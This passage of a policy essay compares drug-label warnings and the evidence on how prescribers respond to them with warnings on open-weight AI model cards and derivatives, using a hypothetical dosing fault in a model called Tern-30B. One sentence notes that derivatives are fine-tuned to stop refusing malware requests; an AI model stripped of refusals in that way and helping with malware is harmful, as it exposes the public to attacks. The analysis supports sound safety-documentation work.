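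The sameness rule helps because correcting the original's label leads to the same correction on every copy, but it also prevents a manufacturer who discovers a danger from warning anyone directly. By contrast, a hobbyist who modifies an AI model can add a warning that Marlow refuses to add, but doesn't have to copy the ones Marlow does add. A hub could require modifiers to pass warnings on and still let them add stronger ones.

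Timing also differs. The FDA told the Court that important new information about drugs old enough to have generics appears infrequently. Patents usually keep generics off the market for years, during which doctors learn a lot about the drug. Modifiers can publish derivatives of a model on the day it comes out, before outsiders have tested it, so later updates matter much more.

### When a copied warning is wrong

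A generic drug can carry the same label as the brand-name drug because the drugs themselves match. People modify an AI model to change something about it, and the change may remove a fault or create one, so the original model's warnings may no longer be accurate.

Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes Tern-30B on thousands of questions about children's medicines, many with weights in pounds. In its tests, the share of dangerous answers falls from 12% to 0.4%. If the company copied Marlow's notice unchanged, its customers would read a failure rate thirty times too high, and some might go back to a worse model. But fine-tuning could also add a fault. If most of the training examples involved one strength of paracetamol syrup, the new model might give the wrong volume for other strengths. Marlow couldn't warn anyone about that fault, because its own model doesn't have it.

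A quantised model is usually the derivative most like the original, so the original's warnings are a sensible first guess about it, but they are a poorer guide to a merged model. Reassuring statements are the most dangerous to copy. If Marlow's card reports that Tern-30B refuses most requests for help with malware, that statement is false for a version fine-tuned to stop refusing, as people have done with thousands of other models.

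Modifiers can often check for a known fault with a short test. If a derivative still gives dangerous doses 12% of the time, 25 test questions have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one. Showing that the fault is gone takes longer, because 25 good answers are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 11%. A modifier with only an hour for testing can therefore usually confirm that a fault remains, but shouldn't announce that it is gone.

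Copying every notice would also lead to over-warning. A merge of four models with five notices each would start with 20, and a merge of four such merges could end up with 80, most of them irrelevant to the new model's users.

### Automatic inheritance with a test status

A hub could avoid many of these problems by displaying the parent's active notices on each derivative's page, along with a status that the modifier can change. The statuses might be:

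| Status | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited, untested | The parent has this fault, and nobody has reported a test of the derivative | Hub, automatically |
| Affected | Tests found the fault in the derivative too | Modifier, with results |
| Not affected | A large enough test found no sign of it | Modifier, with results |
| New | The fault is in the derivative but not in its parent | Modifier |

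The hub should fetch the notice from the parent's page each time it displays it, instead of saving a copy. If Marlow corrected or withdrew its dosing notice, the change would appear on every linked derivative's page, including those whose makers no longer maintain them. To limit over-warning, the hub could show urgent notices in full, put the rest behind a link, and show a notice inherited from several parents only once.

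The main weakness of sending warnings through the hub is that it has to know each model's parent. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, examined 191,375 Hugging Face repositories in May 2026, and only 53.5% named an upstream model. Their searches targeted compact and derived models, so the sample doesn't represent the whole hub, and some of the models were originals with no parent. Even if 80% of modifiers at each step named the parent model, a notice would reach only about half of the derivatives three steps away. Modifiers could reduce the loss by naming the original model as well as the immediate parent.

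The hub could also guess a model's parent. The method that Xu and colleagues used to find parents identified about 94% of the links that an AI model found by reading the same pages. However, it also assigned a parent to roughly three in ten of the models that, according to the AI model, had none. A hub that relied on it would put some warnings on the wrong pages, so it should ask the modifier to confirm a suggested parent before adding a warning.

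None of this helps people who get a derivative outside the hub. Xu and colleagues suggest storing licence information inside the weights file, and developers could do something similar for warnings. The file should contain the original model's identifier and a link to its notices rather than the warning text, which would be as hard to revise as the weights. Conversion and merging software would have to copy the identifier into each new file, and anyone could still remove it.

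### When the original leaves the market

Inheriting warnings also fails if nobody maintains the original model's card. Generic drug manufacturers faced this problem decades earlier. A brand-name company that stops selling a drug must still update its label, but that duty ends if the FDA withdraws the drug's approval for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness (Johns and Holtman, 2016). Generic manufacturers then have to match a label that nobody is updating. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported an FDA estimate that companies had discontinued or withdrawn 1,170 of about 5,600 original drugs for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

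The FDA considered letting each generic drug manufacturer update its own label. It dropped the idea after more than five years because of possible confusion, higher drug costs and new liabilities for manufacturers, according to Citeline's *AAM Commends FDA For Shelving Proposed Rule On Generic Labelling*. The FDA's 2016 draft guidance, *Updating ANDA Labeling After the Marketing Application for the Reference Listed Drug*, described a more centralised process in which one generic manufacturer could propose a change and, if the FDA approved it, the agency could ask the others to make it too.

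Congress gave the FDA a stronger power in the MODERN Labeling Act of 2020, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The FDA can select a generic drug if the original lost its approval for reasons other than safety or effectiveness and a new label would benefit public health. It sends the generic's manufacturers its findings and the proposed change. They have 30 days to agree or explain why they disagree, and after any discussions the FDA can order the change. They must then update electronic labels within 30 days and paper labels at the next printing.

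The FDA can't select a drug for the MODERN Act process solely because of new safety information, although it can consider such information once it has selected one. It can still order safety changes separately under section 505(o)(4), so the MODERN Act is mainly for updating whole labels. The FDA first used it for isotretinoin, an acne drug, and the update included clearer warnings, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Requests Labeling Updates for Generic Isotretinoin Products*.

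In September 2025 the FDA also restored its withdrawn approval of Wellcovorin, a brand-name drug that GSK no longer made, so that GSK could add the treatment of a rare folate deficiency to the label and generic manufacturers could copy the change. GSK then asked the FDA to withdraw the approval again, as Disability Scoop's *FDA Withdraws Company’s Approval Of Drug Touted As Autism Treatment* (2026) reported. The change added a use rather than a warning, but a hub could similarly restore the page of a withdrawn model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that derivatives could inherit a warning from it.

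### Who revises what when someone has gone

No agency can order changes to model cards in this way, so the work falls to whoever is still active.

| Still active | Original's card | Derivative's card |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and modifier | Developer revises it and tells the modifiers it can identify | Modifier tests the derivative and sets the status |
| Modifier only | Hub adds a banner that links to the finding | Modifier revises it and offers the wording to other modifiers |
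| Developer only | Developer revises it and tests the most popular derivatives if it can | Hub shows the inherited notice as untested |
| Neither | Hub adds a banner with the finding and marks the model as unmaintained | Hub shows the same banner, and hosts and deployers run their own tests |

A hub can't easily tell whether a developer has gone or is just slow to respond. It could email the account's owner and wait 30 days before posting a warning banner, or post it at once if the hazard is urgent. The banner should name the people who found the hazard, so that readers don't mistake it for the developer's own statement. A developer who comes back should be able to reply. Hubs don't have the staff to assess every complaint about two million models, but they could start with urgent, reproducible findings about the most downloaded ones.

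Other people can help only if someone has authority to accept their work. Anyone can propose an edit to a model card on Hugging Face, but if the owner has abandoned the account, the proposal stays in a list that few visitors open. Developers could name a successor when they release a model. The successor should be able to post notices but not replace the weights. Otherwise, an attacker who gained control of a popular model's page could upload a malicious version.

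An inference host that sells access to an abandoned derivative is best placed to respond to a new finding. It has the weights and earns money from the model, so it should run the published tests itself and either add a filter or stop offering the model if the fault is serious. A company that runs an abandoned derivative on its own servers has no host to do this. If it can't test the model, it should assume that the original's faults remain and avoid uses where they could hurt someone.

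## What drug warnings have done to prescribing

Researchers have used prescription records for decades to see what doctors did after a drug warning. Goedecke and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the impact of medicines regulatory interventions*, found 153 studies of regulators' safety measures. A warning can reduce a drug's use, improve how doctors choose and monitor patients, or prevent injuries. The first two are meant to prevent injuries, but only 27% of the studies measured any effect on health.

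### How researchers measure the effect

The simplest way to measure a warning's effect is to compare prescriptions in the year before it with those in the year after. This often exaggerates the effect, because doctors may have heard about the danger before the regulator wrote to them. In Canada, use of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone fell substantially between May and October 2007, before the official warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not establish whether the warning added to this decline.

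Suppose doctors write 100 prescriptions for a drug in January and two fewer each month after that. They write an average of 89 a month in the first year and 65 in the second. A warning issued between the two years would appear to have cut prescribing by 27% even if every doctor had ignored it.

An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by using many measurements, usually monthly or quarterly, from both sides of the warning. Researchers fit a line to the earlier measurements, extend it past the date of the warning, and compare it with what doctors then prescribed. The usual model is called segmented regression:

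*use = a + b × time + c × W + d × time since the warning*

Here *a* is the level of use at the start and *b* is the trend before the warning. *W* is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards, so *c* is the sudden change in use at the warning. The last term is zero until the warning, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards.

*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) applied this model to people with dementia in 87 Scottish general practices. Before a warning in March 2004, the share of these patients taking an antipsychotic was rising by 0.61 percentage points a quarter. After the warning, the share dropped by 5.94 points and then rose by only 0.07 points a quarter. Comparing the averages before and after a warning can hide its effect as well as exaggerate it. Here, the average over the next five years was only about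 one point lower than the average before the warning, because the earlier rise had begun from a low level.

An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events in the same month. Some researchers add a comparison, such as a country where the regulator issued no warning or a similar drug without one. But Goedecke and colleagues found that fewer than a third of studies used interrupted time series regression at all.

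Randomised trials would be more reliable, and researchers have run some on a related measure, the computer alerts doctors see while prescribing. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of 56 before-and-after or time series studies. The trials may have tested different alerts or been too small to detect a benefit, but the gap is a reason to suspect that studies without random assignment report too many successes.

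### The average effect

In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA drug warnings. Some warnings changed prescribing quickly, but many had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors mostly prescribed the drug less and increased monitoring only slightly and briefly. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, reports that warnings aimed at one group of patients also modestly reduced use of the drug among people who weren't at risk.

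Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, collected 40 studies of 25 British warnings. Where the data allowed, they reanalysed the results as interrupted time series and estimated the change in prescribing a year after each warning.

| Warning | Average change in prescribing | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the drug | −78% | −60% to −96% |
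| Restriction or change of its approved uses | −34% | −12% to −55% |
| New information without a recommended action | −11% | −8% to −15% |
| Any of these, sent by letter | −47% | −27% to −68% |
| Any of these, published in a bulletin | −13% | −6% to −20% |

Letters may look more effective than they are, because regulators tend to use them for withdrawals. When Weatherburn and colleagues looked only at restrictions and changes of use, prescribing fell by 42% after letters and 17% after bulletins. They rated the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because other events could have changed prescribing at the same time.

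A study designed to avoid some of these problems found a much smaller effect. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) chose 24 warnings from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US by fixed rules instead of relying on published studies. They compared prescribing after each warning with prescribing in a country that had no such warning at the time, or with prescribing in an earlier period. After the 20 warnings that didn't concern dosage, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8%, with a likely range of 0.7% to 10.9%. They fell by more than 10% after only five of the 20.

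Part of the difference probably comes from publication bias, since journals are more likely to publish studies of warnings that worked. Many of the British studies also concerned four well-known classes of medicine, such as antidepressants, while Morrow and colleagues covered 19 classes. But they excluded warnings issued close to other interventions on the same drug, and included only one major restriction of a drug's approved uses. Their 5.8% is therefore a reasonable estimate for an ordinary warning by itself. A regulator that tells doctors to stop using a drug for some purpose can expect a larger response.

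### Two warnings about the same danger

Doctors sometimes prescribe antipsychotics to calm people with dementia, although the drugs have limited benefit and raise the risk of stroke and death. The UK regulator warned about this in 2004 and again in 2009, and Guthrie and colleagues compared the effects of the two warnings in Scotland.

The 2004 warning was a letter to all prescribers, marked "Urgent message". The regulator advised against using the antipsychotics risperidone and olanzapine for the behavioural symptoms of dementia, and asked doctors to review patients already taking drugs of that type. In the next quarter, the share of patients on risperidone fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, and the share on olanzapine from 3.3% to 1.5%. Some patients switched to other antipsychotics, but total antipsychotic use also fell.

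In 2009 the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics. This time it used a bulletin with a limited circulation, which asked doctors to weigh the risks carefully but didn't ask them to review existing patients. Prescribing didn't change immediately, but over the next two years the share of patients on an antipsychotic fell from 18.4% to 13.5%, mostly because fewer patients started taking one. Several other reports on the same danger came out around the same time, so Guthrie and colleagues thought the bulletin's effect was small at best.

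The clearer instructions and the direct letter probably both helped in 2004, but two warnings are too few to separate their effects. The order of the warnings may also have mattered, because by 2009 doctors had had five years to stop prescribing the drugs to the patients who could most easily do without them.

The size of the danger does not easily explain why the regulator chose a bulletin rather than a direct letter. Antipsychotics were killing an estimated 1,800 people with dementia a year in the UK. In the same quarter, doctors received direct letters about seven other drugs, none of which was causing harm on that scale.

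England had the same warnings but also a government commitment to cut antipsychotic use in dementia by two-thirds. A national audit found that use fell from 17.0% of patients in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011, a much larger drop than in Scotland. But English doctors more than doubled the number of people they recorded as having dementia over the same period, so part of the drop may come from counting more people who had never needed the drugs.

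### New patients and existing patients

Doctors seem to find it easier to avoid starting patients on a drug than to take them off it. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning for the asthma drug montelukast, after reports of depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) used insurance records covering roughly 600,000 to 750,000 Americans with asthma at a time. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't taking montelukast started it each month. After the warning, that number fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and stayed low. But the share of all patients taking the drug declined gradually, and by the end of 2022 it was only about 5% lower.

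The warning came in the same month as the first COVID-19 restrictions, when many people stopped visiting doctors. Shanmugam and colleagues checked other non-inhaled asthma drugs and found that their use kept growing, so the pandemic is an unlikely explanation for the decline in total use. The check didn't cover new prescriptions separately, so the pandemic could still account for some of the 30%.

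Many existing patients had good reason to keep taking montelukast. Doctors often prescribe it after other treatments have failed, and a patient who has taken it for years without trouble may reasonably feel safe. A deployer with a working product is in a similar position. If deployers respond like these patients, a revised model card will influence companies choosing a model much more than those already using it.

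A warning may have even less effect on a drug that is still becoming popular. In September 2015, European regulators wrote to doctors telling them not to give mirabegron, a treatment for an overactive bladder, to patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure, and to take care with others whose blood pressure was high. Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues (2018), in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, studied 7,408 practices, nearly all those in England. Mirabegron's share of bladder prescriptions kept growing after the letter, slowing only from 0.294 to about 0.258 percentage points a month.

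This doesn't prove that doctors ignored the letter. The letter ruled out mirabegron only for patients with very high blood pressure. The researchers had totals for each practice, not patient records, and practices could have taken every such patient off the drug without much effect on those totals. The letter also recommended no alternative, and the older bladder drugs can cause confusion in elderly people.

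### Whether the right patients stop

To assess a warning like the one about mirabegron, researchers need to know which patients still take the drug. They had this information for cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors.

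Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, examined the records of more than 20,000 cisapride users in the year before the warning and more than 20,000 in the year after. At three American health-care programmes, the share of users who shouldn't have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24%, 30% to 28%, and 60% to 58%. Simple before-and-after comparisons often exaggerate a warning's effect, yet this one showed almost none. The results were little better among new users, so doctors' reluctance to change an existing treatment can't be the whole explanation.

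Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication about drug safety, described an analysis of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after warnings began to appear on the label. Patients received a forbidden medicine alongside 3.4% of them. The same doctor had prescribed both in half of those cases, so doctors not knowing about each other's prescriptions could explain only the other half. The percentage is lower than those in the other study partly because it doesn't count patients with dangerous illnesses. Pharmaceutical Online (2000) reported in March that Janssen, the manufacturer, would end general sales in the US because the risk remained unacceptable after several label revisions.

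Dutch patients may have been better protected, because pharmacies there use software to check each new prescription against the patient's other medicines. De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues (2002), in *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands*, compared how often cisapride users took one of the risky medicines with how often they would have if they had been as likely to get it as anyone else. In 1996 they took the combinations about as often as expected, but by 1998 they did so only 55% as often as expected. Doctors had received a letter in 1995, the label changed again in 1996 and 1997, and pharmacies added the warnings to their software at different times, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. But doctors were prescribing far more of one risky medicine, the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the combined use of cisapride with risky medicines rose.

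Other warnings have reduced the use of a drug without changing which kinds of patients take it. Regulators in Australia and the UK warned that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer, and identified which patients were at greatest risk. In *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, Kemp-Casey and colleagues found that total use fell substantially over the next 11 months, but they found no sign that doctors had been more careful with those patients. Presumably some people at low risk gave up a useful drug while some at high risk kept taking it.

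Doctors can also follow part of a warning and undo its benefit. In 2013 the FDA warned that the sleeping pill zolpidem could leave people impaired the next morning and advised lower doses. Morrow and colleagues found that doctors switched to weaker pills, but the average quantity dispensed increased, and the total amount of the drug rose by about 18% from an earlier period.

Extra obstacles to prescribing may work better than information alone. Health authorities in Valencia, Spain, wanted doctors to stop prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain not caused by cancer. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that a national warning had no clear benefit, but two regional reviews of patients' medication reduced these prescriptions. The second review, which also made the drug harder to prescribe, produced a steadier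 decline, though prescriptions began to rise again soon after it ended.

### Whether fewer people are hurt

Most use of a dangerous drug can end without any improvement in patients' health. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, studied epoetin and darbepoetin, two drugs that treat anaemia in people receiving chemotherapy. In 2007 the FDA added boxed warnings about blood clots and early death. Among American veterans with cancer and anaemia, use fell from 22% for epoetin and 11% for darbepoetin in 2005 to about 1% each by 2012. Use was already falling before the warnings, but it dropped further when they appeared. The rates of blood clots and death among chemotherapy patients did not fall.

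The warnings may still have prevented some injuries. In earlier trials, 7.5% of cancer patients on these drugs had blood clots, compared with 4.9% of those who didn't take them. If a fifth of patients avoided the drugs, the overall rate of clots would fall by about half a percentage point. A change that small is easy to miss because cancer itself often causes clots.

Weatherburn and colleagues had enough data on seven health outcomes to estimate roughly that the injuries regulators were trying to prevent fell by an average of 10% in the year after a warning, while unintended harms rose by 7%. Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't give the net effect, because they cover different harms, such as suicides and stomach bleeding. Both also rest on only a few warnings, one of which was the withdrawal of a painkiller often used in overdoses. The evidence that warnings change prescriptions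 is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent injuries.

### When a warning causes harm

Researchers often don't check whether a drug warning has caused unintended harm. *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions* found that only 23 of 96 European publications had investigated unintended effects.

Varenicline, a stop-smoking drug, is one of the clearer examples of such harm. The FDA reported suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among its users in November 2007, issued a stronger advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the year after the advisory, the number of patients using varenicline each quarter in the US veterans' health system fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 to 10,182. Prescriptions in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people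 on low incomes, fell by 38.0%.

The difference suggests that an organisation can greatly increase a warning's effect. Congress held a hearing on the use of varenicline in a trial with traumatised veterans, newspapers covered the controversy, and the veterans' health system told its doctors to assess patients for suicide risk before prescribing the drug.

In 2016 a randomised trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in psychiatric harm from varenicline compared with nicotine patches or a placebo. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December. Use among veterans had been recovering slowly since early 2014 and rose faster after the trial, but at the end of 2018, nearly eleven years after the advisory, it was still more than 40% below its peak.

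Desai and colleagues estimated that the decline kept about 20,500 people from quitting smoking and that 454 veterans died as a result. These figures are very uncertain. The researchers assumed that use would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level, and they took the rates of quitting and death from studies of other patients. They may also have counted some veterans more than once, because they worked from separate counts of users for each quarter. But smoking is so dangerous that even a modest loss of effective treatment would have led to some deaths.

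The FDA may have been right to warn. It had alarming reports and no good trial, and if the danger had been real, people could have died while it waited for proof. The more avoidable problem was the wait of almost nine years for a reliable answer.

### The dispute over antidepressants and youth suicide

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency relied on 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

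Desai and colleagues cite figures showing that antidepressant prescriptions for this age group fell from 4.1 million in 2002–2003 to 2.8 million in 2006–2007. Critics of the warning believe it left depressed teenagers untreated and so caused more suicides than it prevented. Robert Gibbons and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that the US youth suicide rate rose 14% between 2003 and 2004. Christine Lu and colleagues published a stronger study in the *BMJ* in 2014, an interrupted time series covering 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below the earlier trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22% above it. Deaths by suicide did not change. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the better-designed studies in 2024 and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and increased both poisonings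 and suicides.

Defenders of the warning dispute the timing in the first claim, since most of the drop in American prescriptions came in 2005, after the rise in suicides. Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael argued in 2014 that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts, since some are accidents and many people who attempt suicide use something else. They also found no matching increase in other national data on self-harm. In the UK, where regulators gave similar advice in 2003, Benedict Wheeler and colleagues found a large drop in prescribing to under-18s but no clear change in suicide or self-harm.

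Both sides agree that young people received fewer antidepressants, and the study by Lu and colleagues is reasonable evidence that some kinds of poisoning became more common. The effect on deaths is much less certain. Suicide is so rare among the young that even a large study can miss a real change, and national rates change for many other reasons. The 24 trials don't settle the question either, because they tested whether the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, not what would happen if doctors stopped treating depression because of a warning.

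### What goes with a larger effect

The size of the change in prescribing is most consistently linked to how firmly the regulator acts. Prescribing falls more when regulators restrict a drug than when they ask doctors to be aware of a risk. But regulators act firmly when the danger is serious, so doctors may be responding partly to the danger itself.

Direct letters have probably worked better than bulletins, although the letters about cisapride and mirabegron failed. The evidence that specific instructions help is weaker than the Scottish example suggests. Morrow and colleagues found that prescribing fell by an average of 11% after warnings with advice relevant to an immediate prescribing decision, compared with 4% after other warnings, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Dusetzina and colleagues found that repeated warnings tended to have larger effects, though often after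 a delay. Warnings probably also work better when there is an acceptable alternative treatment, but few studies have tested this directly.

Checks at the moment of prescribing have some of the best evidence behind them, because researchers have tested computer alerts in randomised trials. But the trials mostly measured prescriptions, and 10 of the 13 didn't report whether patients were healthier.

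More prominent labels are unlikely to be enough. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counted 626 drugs with a boxed warning and cited evidence that doctors often don't follow these warnings. With that many, doctors can't treat each one as exceptional.

### What prescribing has and model deployment lacks

A patient usually can't get a prescription drug without a doctor, who has medical training, a duty to the patient and a licence that can be revoked. The deployer of an open-weight model needs no professional licence and often profits from the product that a warning would restrict. Inference hosts are the closest equivalent to the doctor because they stand between the developer and many users, but they have no comparable professional duty and are not involved when people run their own copies.

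Pharmacists provide a second check. In the Netherlands, their software could catch a dangerous combination of drugs even if the doctor had never read the letter about cisapride. When an engineer starts a server with a model that has a known fault, usually no other person or program checks the intended use against the developer's warnings.

Prescriptions also run out, so a doctor who misses a warning can act on it at the next renewal. In the Dutch study, the median cisapride prescription lasted 30 days. Even with regular renewals, existing use of montelukast fell by only about 5%, so it would be optimistic to expect a larger change from model deployers who never have to renew anything.

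Prescriptions are recorded, so Morrow and colleagues could measure monthly use in five countries and tell when a warning had failed. Download counts for open-weight models are a poor substitute, and even monthly figures from inference hosts would leave out copies run privately.

Model deployers can respond to a warning more easily than doctors in one respect, because one engineer can add a filter that protects every customer of a product, while a drug warning has to change thousands of separate prescribing decisions. The average drop of about 6% in prescriptions is therefore a poor forecast of how people will respond to warnings about models. The response could be much larger for a notice to a few large hosts, and smaller for a notice to people with private copies.

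## How deployers respond to model cards, and how to test a warning

The only field experiment on model cards used download counts to measure how people responded.

### Model cards and downloads

For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. It then compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it did not change.

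Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0%, with a likely range of 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison models showed no clear change. Downloads of the first 26 rose by only 2.2%, about the same as the comparison models' 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. A few unusual models among the 16 could explain the difference between the batches just as well.

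Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that anyone acted on a warning. The new cards also explained what each model did and how to use it, which would attract users whether or not they read about its limits. A successful warning might reduce downloads by persuading people to choose another model, or leave downloads unchanged if deployers respond by adding a filter to a copy they already have.

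*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study but not an experiment, found the same link between cards and downloads across 66,909 Hugging Face models. The median card had 451 words among the most-downloaded tenth and 234 among the bottom 80%. Given one model from each group, a program trained to tell the groups apart ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time, and card length was the most useful of its 26 inputs. Wu and colleagues caution that long cards may not cause popularity. Developers whose models are already popular have more reason to write them.

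They also didn't measure whether cards discussed risks. They read 18 popular cards, 12 of which mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, but they didn't read unpopular cards for comparison. Popular cards had more code examples and more links to papers and code, which help people get a model running. Safety text probably matters less. Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between downloads and safety-related words, although all 500 of their models were already popular.

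Deployers also can't rely on a detailed card as a sign that a model performs well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that some well-documented models perform well and others don't.

### What people take from a card

Deployers have to understand a model card before acting on it, and older interview research suggests that many readers don't understand the cards. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Each analyst explored the card of a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Nearly half couldn't say correctly what the model did, and three of those who could weren't confident about it. One participant reported losing patience after searching for information for 30 to 40 seconds.

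The analysts found the material on ethics and unintended uses too vague to act on. One asked how anyone would know which uses were unintended. The researchers also showed them a redesigned card with plainer language, warnings and a way to try out sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to understand, but only four thought its ethically difficult examples could prompt a discussion. Two worried that more guidance on safety would make people feel safer than they should. The redesign seems to have helped the analysts understand the model much more than it helped them think about its risks.

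In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested whether reminders would improve the model cards developers write. They gave 16 data scientists an incomplete card to work on. Eight used a tool that displayed the recommended sections, explained each one and flagged empty ones. Three of those eight added ethical considerations, and none of the other eight did. The result is encouraging but weak, because all three would fall in the same group one time in five even if the tool had no effect. The experiment also did not test how people respond to the cards they read.

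The experiments in the RiskRAG paper come closest to a deployer's decision. One compared detailed risk reports with standard model cards. Rao and colleagues asked developers to email their manager for permission to use a hiring model, explaining its risks and how to reduce them. Developers rated the detailed report about one point higher out of five for its coverage of risks. But the task told them to argue for using the model, so it couldn't show whether a risk report would lead anyone to reject it. Another study in the paper tested whether the reports helped people choose between models, which is closer to a real decision but still doesn't involve a product with customers.

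### What people who reuse models look for

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 people who build software with other people's models and 50 who publish models on Hugging Face. Among the reusers, 40.3% called a model's size critical when choosing one, and 37.5% said the same of its documentation. The ten kinds of information listed for rating didn't include known risks, so the survey can't show how much reusers value a warning.

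It did ask reusers to choose their three main worries about reusing a model.

| Worry | Share of reusers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Performance doesn't match the developer's claims | 42.1% |
| Documentation is incomplete or unclear | 31.6% |
| Results can't be reproduced | 25.3% |
| Use might break the licence | 23.2% |
| Outputs have hidden biases | 20.0% |
| Training data is contaminated or has other problems | 20.0% |
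| Weights or code have security vulnerabilities | 18.9% |

A developer could write warnings that address these worries. Reusers worry most about performance claims, and a notice such as "this model gets children's doses wrong 12% of the time" corrects one. They may assume that a paragraph on "ethical considerations" is meant for other people.

Reusers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said that when a card leaves something out, they search GitHub and published papers, ask other users, run their own tests or switch to another model. One respondent wrote that if doubts remain, "I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". When they suspect a bias or security flaw in a model they have built on, respondents said they mostly test their own product and rely less on tracing which components came from that model. One described containing the problem, evaluating it and changing the model if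 necessary.

These answers suggest that some deployers would act on a warning, but people often overstate how careful they are. Only about 5% of the invited reusers responded, and those who did may care more about documentation than those who didn't.

Publishers and reusers also disagreed about where information belongs. About 65% of publishers said they put test results in the README file, while 38% of reusers expected them in the model card. On Hugging Face the README file is the model card, so part of this disagreement may be about names. Even so, a reader who is told to "see the model card" may not know which file to open.

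People's questions on Hugging Face are mostly about getting models to work. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on the site, some under more than one topic.

| Topic | Threads |
|---|---|
| Access and licensing | 137 |
| Running and deploying the model | 121 |
| Documentation and tutorials | 72 |
| Bugs and errors | 36 |
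| Bias and content moderation | 4 |

Users may pay attention to hazards even though only four threads were about bias and moderation. Liu and colleagues counted poor output, including made-up facts, as a complaint about the models' capabilities, and it was the most common one in that category. A user who noticed Tern-30B's dosing fault would probably have reported it as a wrong answer or a bug. People who read a warning and follow it also have little reason to post about it.

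*From Release to Adoption* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 840 problem reports from 31 open-source projects that reuse models. The reports fall into seven themes, including model usage, output quality, hardware and documentation, but no theme is specifically about safety. Problems involving models took significantly longer to resolve than the projects' other problems. A deployer who decides to act on a warning may therefore need weeks to do so.

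### How developers decide what to write

Developers rarely hear whether anyone uses their warnings, and this affects what they write. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. One had written extensively about ethical considerations but never received feedback on the bias and limitations section. Another, whose team had tested its model for harmful behaviour, said people approved of the section but "don't find it necessary". A third said users skipped the documentation and asked for advice on Discord, a chat service.

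Some developers concluded that such sections weren't worth the effort. They may be right about their own readers, but a lack of responses is poor evidence, because a company that reads about a limitation and chooses another model doesn't usually write to explain why. If developers write less because nobody responds, later deployers will have less information to respond to.

Commercial and legal worries also discourage disclosure. One developer asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another worked at a start-up that put efficiency figures, which help sell a model, ahead of tests for bias and false answers. Some developers withheld details of their training data because it included copyrighted material or because the details would help competitors.

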